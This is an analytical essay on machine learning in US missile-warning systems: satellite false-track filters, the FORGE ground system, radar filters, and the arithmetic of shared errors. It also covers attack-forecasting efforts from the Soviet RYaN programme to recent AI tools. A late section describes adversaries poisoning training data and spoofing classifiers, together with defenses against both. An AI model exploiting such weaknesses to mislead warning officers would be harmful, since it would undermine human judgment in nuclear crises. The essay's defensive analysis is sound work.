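An infrared warning satellite works much like a digital camera that records heat. Its detector, a focal plane array, turns infrared radiation into an electrical signal for each pixel, and these signals form an image. A distant rocket fills too few pixels for software to recognise its shape, so the software has to find a spot that is brighter than its surroundings and moves from one image to the next as a rocket would.

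Most of the image is warm ground, sunlit cloud, fires and gas flares, which engineers call clutter. The simplest way to remove clutter is to subtract an earlier image from the latest one, so that anything unchanged disappears. The software then counts any remaining pixel above a threshold as a detection. A higher threshold rejects more glints of sunlight but also more dim rockets.

The next task is to link detections from successive images into a track. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes this process for a new generation of satellites. A single satellite produces a two-dimensional track, which gives the object's position in the image, its motion and its brightness, but not its distance. If several satellites record the same object from different angles, ground software can combine their tracks into a three-dimensional one.

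The track can then help to identify the missile, because each type has a typical burn time, pattern of brightening and acceleration, and timing for dropping its stages. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. The American system already made such comparisons in 1980 by matching heat sources to recordings of Soviet missiles, so the possible benefit of AI is more accurate matching, especially when two launches of the same missile look somewhat different.

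Software calculates the predicted impact area mainly from physics. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts, and its position, speed and direction at that moment determine where it will land. For a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, a 1% error in the estimated speed moves the predicted landing point by roughly 400 kilometres. Machine learning cannot recover information that the sensors did not collect, though a view from another satellite can reduce the error. Hypersonic weapons are harder to predict because they can manoeuvre in flight, so software cannot calculate their path from the first few minutes. Finally, the ground system puts the track into a standard message and sends it to military and intelligence users.

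| Step | Ordinary method | What a learned program might add |
|---|---|---|
| Removing clutter | Subtract earlier images and apply a threshold | Recognition of cloud edges and other patterns that change between images |
| Sorting tracks | Fixed limits on speed, height and duration | A judgment based on dozens of features together |
| Identifying the missile | Comparison with stored recordings | Tolerance of differences between launches |
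| Combining sensors | Geometry and the time of each report | Matching of reports that are late, incomplete or slightly inconsistent |
| Checking instruments | Test signals and fixed limits on noise and temperature | Detection of an unusual drift before it crosses a limit |

The last of these uses gets the least attention. Agahi proposes that AI could look for odd patterns in sensor readings and flag warnings caused by a faulty instrument for operators. This seems a sensible use of machine learning, since a satellite produces years of ordinary readings to learn from. The public descriptions of the programmes below do not mention it.

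### The filter for false tracks

Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites and ground equipment, held a competition for ideas among its staff in 2022. The winning proposal was False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) describes the problem it was meant to solve. Personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

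These two figures probably count different things. If the 6,500 events included the false alarms, only about five a month would be real, yet there were more than 200 orbital launch attempts alone in 2023, or about 18 a month. In either case, a "false alarm" here is a false track on an operator's screen, and almost none of these tracks would reach NORAD as a warning of attack.

Northrop Grumman developed the filtering software for the main American warning satellites, the geosynchronous satellites of the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which stay above fixed points on the equator. Its algorithms learned from operators' logs of past events. They examine dozens of features of each track, such as its speed, motion and altitude, and classify it as real or false. The filter works alongside the existing processing software without replacing it, so the Space Force could presumably remove it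 if it performed badly.

Sodders reports that, in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. Reim gives the same figure in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. This is a useful result, but how reassuring it is depends on how many of the tracks were real, which neither account reports.

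When a test produces no errors in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. If one track in 1,200 was real, the study contained about 83 real ones, and the filter might still discard up to

3/83 ≈ 3.6%

of real launches. If the developers had gathered 10,000 real tracks for the purpose, the limit would fall to 0.03%. Both figures also assume that future launches resemble the ones in the study. None of those was a nuclear attack on the United States.

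Even if the filter removed four-fifths of the false tracks, operators would still deal with 240 for each real one. John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and Space Systems Command expected new satellites to add to the total. The software may therefore do more to stop the workload growing than to reduce it.

Stengel presented the software as help for "the human in the loop", but Sodders describes its aim as showing operators fewer false events. If the filter wrongly hides a track, operators cannot correct the mistake because they never see the track. Moving doubtful tracks down a list, or to a second display that someone reviews, would be safer, although reviewing them would use some of the time the filter saves. Public accounts do not explain which arrangement Northrop chose.

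Space Systems Command planned to accept the software for operational use by March 2025. In November 2026, Agahi still described it as a tool that could help operators if it succeeded. There is no published figure for its performance on live data.

### FORGE, the new ground system

The larger programme is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE, which is meant to replace the SBIRS ground system. Space Systems Command lists its four parts: a computing framework developed with Raytheon, processing software from SciTec, a command-and-control system for the satellites, and a set of relay ground stations. SciTec's software turns the infrared images into usable detections and tracks, so it would contain most of the machine learning.

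SciTec won the main production agreement in August 2022 after a 12-month prototype competition, and another in March 2023 after a nine-month "fly-off" for sensor-specific software. Those contests must have produced comparative results, but the Space Force has not published them.

FORGE has passed two operational acceptances, the official approvals that a system is ready for real use. The first came in April 2024 at a centre in Colorado that analyses infrared data for intelligence and for commanders in the field. According to SatNews' *SSC achieves operational acceptance of OPIR Battlespace Awareness Center (OBAC) on FORGE* (2024), the framework performed "in family with the legacy system", or about as well as the old one, during a trial with real events. The framework did not yet include SciTec's processing software.

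The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted that software on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation at the time, said the software would make warnings faster and more accurate, and did not mention AI. SciTec (2025) advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said that this, along with better image processing and signal detection, was dramatically increasing the system's sensitivity. Neither gave a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with the older software. SciTec's claim is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because lowering the detection threshold would also make a system more sensitive, but would cause more false alarms.

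It is also unclear how much FORGE contributes to the warning that would reach a president. In Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025), programme manager Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller said FORGE would fully replace the old system for strategic missile warning once its command-and-control part was finished. The acceptance four months later did not include that part, so it shows that software with some machine learning has entered missile-warning operations, but not that this software now produces the assessment of an attack on North America.

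However, more and more data will pass through FORGE. It already processes data from the remaining satellites of the Defense Support Program, which dates from the 1970s, according to Space Systems Command. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reports that it has since taken in data from a newer wide-field satellite. *Ground system for missile warning satellites* (Taylor, 2026) describes how the ground system for satellites in medium orbits will connect to it too. Watching from several directions is a good defence against false alarms caused by sunlight, such as Petrov's, but it helps less if one program misjudges the data from all the satellites.

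### Filtering on the satellite itself

The Space Development Agency, another part of the Space Force, is building a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. The satellites are meant to detect and track hypersonic weapons that are dimmer than ordinary missiles and harder for the high satellites to follow. Losing a few of them would also matter less than losing one of the few high satellites now in use.

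Low orbit makes clutter much harder to remove. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit stays above the same place, so the background in its images hardly moves. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given area in about ten minutes, and every coastline and cloud edge shifts between images. Its software has to separate a faint target's motion from the background's. Defense Department officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain aspect of the tracking satellites. The agency developing the satellites replied that its contractors had demonstrated their clutter algorithms several times from low orbit, on a range of targets. GAO does not say whether the algorithms use machine learning or hand-written rules, and it gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

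The demonstration satellites, which began launching in April 2023, detected missile launches, but an operator told each one when to record, in ten-minute windows, and the raw data then took days to reach the ground. The software for processing images on board reached the first satellite only in March 2025. Such a test can show that a sensor detects a missile when people know one is coming. It provides little information about what a warning centre most needs to know, which is how many false tracks the sensor would produce during months of continuous watching.

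The first operational group, which began launching in September 2025, is meant to detect missile launches without prompting. According to GAO, this is the agency's first attempt. The agency launched the satellites before it had finished testing the ground system. It does not expect the tracking satellites to reach full capability until they are joined by a third operational group, which is planned to begin launching in 2029.

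The satellites will do most of the filtering themselves. They are to send finished tracks to the ground continuously, and raw images only when there is capacity to spare. This saves time and bandwidth, but if the software rejects a real missile as clutter, officers on the ground may not have the image they need to find the mistake.

Several of the contractors building the operational satellites use the same supplier for their infrared sensor and its clutter software. GAO treats this as an advantage because lessons from the demonstration satellites can carry over, and it does help with fixing known faults. But an unknown fault could affect satellites from different manufacturers at the same moment, so officers would be wrong to treat matching reports from ten such satellites as ten separate confirmations.

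### NORAD's radar filters and the 2023 balloon

NORAD's experience with balloons shows that a filter can make a warning system miss real objects. Brown et al. recount in an article for the Air Force's Air University that a Chinese surveillance balloon entered American airspace near the Aleutian Islands on 28 January 2023, and that the Air Force shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, then publicly acknowledged that his command had failed to detect earlier balloons.

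The radars involved look for aircraft and are separate from the missile-warning radars, but the principle is the same. VanHerck explained that operators set "velocity gates", which remove slow objects from the data. The gates keep birds and weather from crowding the screens, but they can also filter out balloons.

After the balloon crossed the country, NORAD adjusted the filters to show more small, slow objects. Between 10 and 12 February, fighters shot down three objects, one off the coast of Alaska, one over Yukon and one over Lake Huron. President Biden said a few days later that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. VanHerck attributed the sudden discoveries partly to the new settings and partly to greater alertness. NORAD did not publish how many extra tracks the change produced.

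The gates were so simple that officers knew exactly what the rule excluded and could change it within days once they had a reason. Brown et al. recommend machine learning to help process this sort of data, and a learned filter might well separate balloons from birds better than speed alone can. But it would need labelled examples of balloons, and a system that discarded slow objects would have collected very few. A filter for false missile tracks could create the same gap in its training data if the Space Force trained later versions only on tracks that an earlier version had let through.

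### How often an alarm would be real

Some false alarms will get past any filter, so officers have to decide how much to believe the alarms that remain. That depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the system's accuracy. The following numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose that a real attack occurs once in 1,000 years, that one type of sensor raises a serious false alarm once a year, and that each type of sensor detects 99% of real attacks.

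In 1,000 years, the first sensor would raise 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. The sensor misses almost nothing, yet nearly all its alarms are false.

If a second sensor also detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, the two together would report 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98 real attacks and one false one over the same period. An alarm from both would therefore be real about half the time. This large improvement depends entirely on the second sensor's errors being independent of the first's.

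If one false alarm in ten occurs on both sensors, there are 100 false double alarms instead of one, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 1%. The table also shows the effect of a filter that removes 80% of the first sensor's false alarms but none of its real ones.

| False alarms that also fool the second sensor | Chance that a double alarm is real, no filter | Same, with the filter |
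|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 5% |

The filter improves the odds in every row. But if engineers used the same learned model for both sensors, and this raised the share of errors in common from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the chance that a double alarm was real would fall from 49% without the filter to 5% with it. The number of alarms would still fall by 80%, so the system would seem better to the people who used it every day.

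These results depend on the assumed frequency of attack, which nobody knows. In a severe crisis an attack is more likely, so the same double alarm is more likely to be real. In 1983 Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even, without a radar report. By the numbers above, his estimate was far too high, although relations were unusually bad that month. Analysts have tried to forecast the danger before any launch, which has its own difficulties, and some have proposed using calculations like this one to set a numerical limit on accidents. The comparison between the rows requires neither a forecast nor a limit, because shared errors make a double alarm less trustworthy at any frequency of attack.

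### Keeping the second sensor independent

Dual phenomenology protects only against errors that begin in one type of sensor. The two channels can still share a trained model, a set of simulated attacks, a code library or a program that merges their reports.

Satellites and radars also share information by design. A satellite report can guide where a radar looks, and the radar's software might then accept a weaker echo than it otherwise would. This finds real missiles sooner, but the radar's report is no longer fully independent of the satellite's.

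Two companies that worked on FORGE, on the satellite side, now also have contracts for the next generation of ground radars. In August 2026 SciTec, which wrote FORGE's processing software and had been bought by Firefly Aerospace, won $93.7 million of work on a common design for modernised ground radars, according to Firefly's *Firefly's SciTec Awarded $94 Million U.S. Space Force Contract* (2026). ExecutiveBiz reports that Raytheon, which worked on FORGE's framework, received $309.5 million for the same project, and that a third company, WildStar, received $20.2 million. The plan covers the five upgraded early-warning radars. These contracts don't show that the satellite and radar channels will share models, code or training data, but the Space Force has not said publicly how it will keep the two channels separate.

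The Space Force plans to give eight early-warning and surveillance radars a common design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World* reports that the project will replace equipment from the antennas to the data processors at the sites, some of which have operated since the 1970s. In Breaking Defense's *Space Force to overhaul legacy ground-based missile defense radar systems*, a spokesperson described "a single computerized brain" for all eight. One design will be easier to maintain and protect than eight ageing ones, but a fault in it could appear at every site. The Missile Defense Agency also plans new object-classification software for the early-warning radars, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* (2025). It is unclear from the brief public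 notice whether that software will use machine learning.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, plans to go further. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, closed on 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that combines radar data, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single, constantly updated account of space and missile threats. Results must appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The output would go to operators' screens and directly to other machines, and could be used in "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows."

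In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) presents the project mainly as help for missile defence, where speed is clearly valuable because crews must decide within seconds how to use scarce interceptors. The call does not mention nuclear command or NORAD's attack assessments. DIU had only asked for proposals, so there are no results yet.

If the engine did feed a nuclear warning, its speed would matter much less, because faster software cannot shorten the wait for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon. Merging the sources could do harm if officers received one confident answer instead of comparing two, as they had before. DIU requires each output to include its reasoning, a confidence score and the origin of its data. Those records would help an officer see that two apparent confirmations came from the same sensor, provided there was time to read them.

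Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification for a simplified missile-interception problem. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. People tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and two models trained on the same scenarios may well do the same.

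Engineers therefore have to measure shared errors directly. They can test both channels on the same set of confusing events and count how often both report an attack. By the rule that applied to Northrop's filter, they would need about 3,000 suitable events with no joint failures to show with 95% confidence that both channels wrongly report an attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such events. At one serious false alarm a year, collecting that many from live operation would take 3,000 years, so the events have to come from recordings and simulations.

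A simpler precaution, which uses no AI, is to show officers the satellite and radar conclusions separately, beside any merged picture. Separate software would produce each conclusion from its own data. Essentially the same arrangement let officers see within a minute in November 1979 that NORAD's display did not match the sensor data.

### Training for an attack nobody has recorded

Engineers have to simulate whatever is missing from recordings of real launches. For new or rarely tested missiles, Hruby and Miller suggest basing the simulated signatures on the physics of rocket combustion. A whole attack is harder to simulate, since it might involve hundreds of missiles at once, jamming, and the loss of some sensors in the first minutes.

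Live tests can fill only part of the gap. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, points out that range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing, and that the simulations used to supplement it need rigorous validation. Engineers can validate parts of a simulated attack, for instance by comparing a simulated exhaust plume with a recorded one, but they have nothing to compare the whole simulated attack with.

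Developers can still test how a model handles something new. They can leave an entire type of missile out of the training data and see whether the model recognises it later. They can also vary the simulations widely, so that the model does not come to depend on details the programmers happened to choose. New software can run beside the old on live data for months, with no effect on any warning, while analysts study each disagreement. These tests can reveal failures in conditions easier than those of an attack, but they cannot prove that the software would work in a real one.

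The scores that a model attaches to its answers need separate attention. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 tracks it scores at 90% turn out to be real launches. A model can be accurate on its training data and badly calibrated in use. Suppose that engineers train it on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and that in this mixture a score of 99% is correct 99 times in 100. In service, false tracks might outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1. The odds that a track with the same score is real are then

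99 × (1/1,200) ≈ 0.08 to 1,

which is a probability of about 8%. An officer who read the score as near certainty would be badly wrong.

Engineers can correct for this if they know the true proportions, as they do for ordinary launches. They cannot check the calibration of a score for "nuclear attack on the United States", because no such attack has ever happened. A less misleading display might show how well the track matches a known missile and let people with other information judge the likelihood of an attack.

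Deliberate deception differs from chance error because an adversary can search for the conditions in which a model fails. Hruby and Miller use "poisoning" to mean corrupting training data and "spoofing" to mean using deceptive inputs. Poisoning is often hard to discover until the model makes a mistake. The adversary might be trying to hide a real missile among the clutter or to make something harmless look like an attack.

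The usual defenses against poisoning are to record where every training example came from, restrict who can change the data, and compare each new version of a model with the last on a protected set of test cases. That comparison matters even more for systems like DIU's, because DIU gives proposals credit for automated retraining during operation. Hruby and Miller call for rigorous tests before deployment and continuous checks afterwards to guard against spoofing, but they warned in 2021 that methods for testing AI this way were still very early.

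A simple program can also check detections against physics, rejecting any claimed missile that accelerates faster than a rocket could, whatever score a classifier gives it. An adversary who fools the infrared software must also produce a matching radar echo on the right path at the right time. This is difficult if the radar has its own software and training data, but less so if a single model interprets both the infrared and radar data.

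## Forecasting an attack before launch, from Soviet RYaN to current tools

Satellites and radars can detect a missile attack only after launch. If intelligence could show days earlier that an attack was coming, leaders would not have to decide in minutes. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to get this kind of strategic warning from a computer model and a long list of suspicious signs. The KGB called the effort RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents use VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise".

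Soviet leaders had good reasons to want earlier warning of an attack. The fullest American study is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House. It found that Soviet bombers needed many hours, perhaps days, to prepare for war, and that only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were normally at sea. New radars and satellites had lengthened the warning of an American land-based missile attack from about 13 minutes to about 30. Then, in late 1983, NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and Soviet planners probably cut their estimate of Moscow's warning time to eight minutes. They believed the missile had a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its real range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

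### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed its model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. The model compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union and the United States, a balance that Soviet writers called the correlation of forces. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they expected a falling Soviet score to warn them of an attack.

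According to the Board, the model held 40,000 weighted data items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. Specialists apparently set the weights themselves, which would make it a rules-based system.

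The model gave American power a fixed value of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and more comfortable at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would have attacked within a few weeks of falling below 40, but the words that might show who claimed this are censored. The Board found no military plan tied to the score. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received results every month, but the Board did not know how much they influenced the leaders. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that they found a number persuasive.

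The score may have been roughly right about strength. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its plans required. The mistake was to treat Soviet weakness as evidence of American intentions. A bad harvest or a new American bomber could lower the score without anyone in Washington planning a war. Machine learning would not have corrected this, because the link between superiority and attack was an assumption and there was no data to learn it from.

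### Cars at the White House

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services also began watching for direct signs of an attack. The KGB catalogued these signs in *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in East German files. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) repeats a published count of 292 indicators. The ordinary causes in this table are only examples.

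| Sign in the KGB's catalogue | Possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|
| Unusually many official cars at the White House | A budget dispute |
| Officials working late or leaving dinners early | A crisis in some other part of the world |
| Former presidents arriving in Washington | A state funeral |
| Military units cancelling leave | An exercise |
| Missile submarines hurrying out of port | An exercise, or a storm |
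| Troops staying at high readiness "under the pretext" of an exercise | An exercise |

With a list this long, some signs will always be present. Suppose that each of the 292 had a 1% chance of appearing on any given day for harmless reasons, independently of the others. Officers would see about three a day, and the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − 0.99²⁹² ≈ 0.95.

The signs are not independent, because a crisis or a large exercise produces dozens of them at once, when officers most fear an attack.

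The KGB's own experts understood part of the problem. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recorded their advice in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), after a meeting that August. KGB Major General Shapkin warned against being misled by the sheer number of signs of an attack. He noted that about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might produce only a few of the signs. He wanted to keep only those that an attacker could not avoid. The KGB did not give the list of signs to its officers abroad, partly for secrecy and partly so that they would not send back stock phrases.

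Moscow asked for reports every month, which seems to have encouraged officers to find things to report. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he never believed an attack was coming. His station ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent reports that he later thought might have added to the alarm. Moscow then had what looked like confirmation from abroad, in reports it had requested itself. An *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published history of American foreign relations gives this account.

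Officers had every incentive to report more. In a September 1984 letter described by History News Network, the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, told his staff that their most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". Officers risked little by passing on a meaningless sign, but withholding a real one might have helped to cause a catastrophe. Reporting continued even as relations improved. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986) lists NATO's consultations after the Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* includes a monthly report from April 1989.

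It is uncertain how closely the KGB connected these reports to the computer. In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) say that agents' indicators were among the model's 40,000 items. Yet in August 1984 Shapkin was still describing plans to process RYaN reports with new technology. The KGB had created its central RYaN division only the month before and had set aside 300 posts for the work. The familiar account, which Rautenbach repeats, therefore probably combines arrangements from different years when it describes 300 officers feeding 292 signs into a computer before the crisis of November 1983.

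### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 version had new features. Jones and colleagues mention a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers during the larger series of exercises that included Able Archer. Some American crews also taxied aircraft out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

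On 2 November, Soviet commanders put fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, later estimated that at least 108 armed aircraft would have been ready to take off within 30 minutes if the order covered every regiment. The Soviet air force also stopped most of its flights for about a week. American analysts missed this at first because the pause overlapped with a weekend and the 7 November holiday, when they expected little flying.

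Perroots's commander asked him whether to raise the alert level of American forces in response. He advised waiting because the evidence was too thin. In December he saw a second report describing Soviet "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" during the exercise. In a 1989 memorandum, reproduced in the *Editorial Note*, Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from the alert level that NATO was simulating. A real American alert would have given them several more signs to report.

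The Board called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". This is an awkward case for anyone who wants to improve warning with more data, because Perroots might have recommended a more dangerous response if a system had given him the complete picture in time.

Historians and intelligence officials still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. The Board concluded that some Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American first strike and that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter one. Jones and colleagues regard its report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real. A historical study published by the CIA (1997) also described genuine fear as closer to the truth than propaganda. The National Security Archive (2018) has since published a secret speech Yuri Andropov gave as head of the KGB and high-level warnings about NATO's autumn exercises.

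American intelligence estimates in 1984, however, dismissed the Soviet war talk as propaganda and noted that only selected air units had gone on alert. When Perroots reopened the question in 1989, two officials replied that he had no new data that would change the broad conclusions, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet measures had more to do with unstable leadership in Moscow. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argued that Soviet leaders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYaN was barely working at the time. On 7 November 1983, during the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that Moscow had made no central decisions yet on how to prevent a surprise attack, which fits Miles's view of RYaN.

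There is good evidence of a general Soviet fear of attack, but much less that leaders in Moscow mistook this exercise for an attack. None of the published documents shows them about to launch. Gordievsky, the main source on RYaN, did not know about the air force alert, so the link between RYaN and the alert is an inference. The State Department's historians say the motive for the alert "remains unclear".

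The Board's main recommendation, which did not involve computers, was that analysts set out each plausible explanation with two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. For example, analysts might have put the chance that Soviet fear was genuine at 20%, the harm of ignoring a genuine fear at 100 units, and the harm of needlessly reassuring a bluffing opponent at one unit. The expected harm would then be 20 units for ignoring the fear and 0.8 for reassurance, so reassurance would be the better choice even though the fear was probably not genuine. Perroots proposed an even simpler step, moving the yearly exercise away from the Soviet holiday.

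### "Days", according to NORAD

The modern claim that software can detect an attack in preparation comes mainly from the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). NORAD ran them with Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which defends the American homeland. General VanHerck led both commands. The first experiment, in December 2020, was a digital table-top exercise that tested AI alerts about major rivals' force movements, and STRATCOM took part, according to NORTHCOM. The third, in July 2021, involved all 11 U.S. combatant commands.

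After the third experiment, VanHerck said that the tools could give warning "days" ahead, "not minutes and hours", as Defense Daily reported. The software looked for changes in incoming data. If activity at a site crossed a threshold, it could direct another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, to take a closer look. Engadget's *Pentagon believes its precognitive AI can predict events 'days in advance'* gives the example of satellite images of a rival's submarines, whose hurried departure was also on the KGB's list. In The Independent's *US military tests AI software that could let it predict events*, VanHerck says that he is "not sure there's new technology here". He compared it to the way Amazon and Google pool their data.

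The public evidence is much narrower than the claim. VanHerck described a scenario about contested supply lines, such as a challenge to the Panama Canal, in Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). In the last stage, real forces responded to simulated threats, according to The Watch (2021), a magazine about homeland defence. An exercise like this can show that commands can share data and plan together faster, but not that the software would pick out real preparations for war, because the organisers wrote the threats. The military published no figures for false alerts or missed events. VanHerck warned that his two commands did not have enough AI capability, according to FedScoop's *Northern Command*.

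Software of this kind would have some advantages over RYaN. A KGB officer told to report more cars than usual had to know how many were usual, whereas a program could estimate this from years of daily images. Career concerns also wouldn't influence its reports. Still, it could recreate RYaN's feedback. Each alert sends more sensors to the suspected site, and the additional images will contain more oddities, which could trigger further alerts. If a commander lowers the alert threshold during a crisis, alerts will also increase even if nothing on the ground has changed. Designers could reduce the feedback from repeated imaging by correcting for how often each site was observed and by always using some of the extra observations on randomly chosen sites.

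### Stopping missiles before they fly

"Left of launch" is the military's term for disrupting a missile before launch, by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. The New Republic traces its first public use to a 2014 memorandum by the heads of the American army and navy. The magazine argued in 2026 that AI is entering both the systems that predict launches and those that find what to disrupt.

The New Republic's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for decision software. The company reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic takes this as a sign that the company's software could serve left-of-launch operations, but does not show that anyone has used it to select targets for them.

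Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. The New Republic doubts that this is good enough for nuclear decisions. The figure means little unless we know what the predictions were, since a program could have scored 100% that year by predicting each day that no nuclear war would begin.

Company officials also say they helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan. They say their software showed that activity at Pakistani bases, which India could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, was something else. Preventing such a mistake would be an excellent use of this kind of tool, but the only evidence that it happened is the company's own account.

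### More time, or a reason to strike first

VanHerck told Breaking Defense that having options earlier could help avoid a war. With a few days' notice, leaders could telephone the other side, check the evidence with other sensors, and move bombers and submarines out of danger. They would then have less reason to launch those forces under attack. Such notice would have been very useful to the Soviet Union in 1983, when most of its submarines were in port.

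Dispersing forces and leaders resembles preparing for war. The KGB's catalogue of warning signs includes submarines leaving port, extra aircraft joining the alert force and leaders moving to shelters, all of which a frightened but peaceful government might order. If both sides use software that watches for these signs, one side's precaution can set off the other's alarm. A private call or an extra satellite pass carries much less of this risk, so it would make sense to try those first.

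Experts at workshops that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held in 2020 found it hard to believe that a government would attack because of a forecast alone. They expected leaders to wait for tangible evidence, such as a detected launch. Rautenbach is less confident. He argues that leaders may be impatient in a crisis, that their trust in machines may grow, and that waiting for a launch would defeat the purpose of a forecast. The last argument is weak, because a forecast can be useful for diplomacy or for dispersing forces even if nobody would attack because of it. Impatience is a more serious concern, especially in a country whose doctrine favours striking first, as Soviet military writing did.

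A simple calculation shows how better tracking changes the temptation. Suppose that a leader puts the loss from suffering a first strike at 100. Striking first would cost 80, because some enemy missiles would survive and hit back, and waiting would cost nothing if no attack was coming. Considering only expected losses, striking first looks better when the chance of an attack is above

80 / 100 = 80%.

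If tracking lets a country destroy more of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the loss from striking first might fall to 50, and the threshold would fall to 50%. The same software might also give the leader a higher estimate of the chance of an attack.

The rival can make this calculation too. Shanahan, the retired general, calls it especially destabilising for states to use AI to find and continuously track one another's nuclear forces. A government that thinks its missiles are about to become targets may launch them sooner, or authorise field commanders to do so. Left-of-launch weapons add to that fear. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in The New Republic, warned that Russia and China would see a first-strike capability in what the United States called missile defence. A country that used the same data to warn of attacks and to plan such strikes would struggle to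 persuade them otherwise.

### Testing a forecast of something that has never happened

Developers of forecasting software, like those of missile-warning software, have no real nuclear attack to test it on, and its peacetime record is very weak evidence of its accuracy. Suppose one program puts the daily chance of an attack at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100,000. The first implies a 99.6% chance of ten years without an attack, and the second 96.4%. Ten such years would therefore only slightly favour the first program, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

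Responding to a warning also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right. If a program predicts an attack and the government disperses its forces, but no attack comes, the program may have been wrong or the dispersal may have deterred the enemy. The KGB could have claimed every month without an attack as a success. A pre-emptive strike would make it impossible to learn whether the enemy would have attacked.

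A program can be partly tested on related events that do happen, such as missile tests, submarine patrols and conventional invasions, provided that someone records each forecast beforehand and compares it with the forecast from a simple rule. Retired General Stanley McChrystal, who advises Rhombus, says that its software predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than American agencies did. Even if that is true, a nuclear attack could be harder to predict, because an army takes weeks to gather at a border, while missiles already on alert need little visible preparation.

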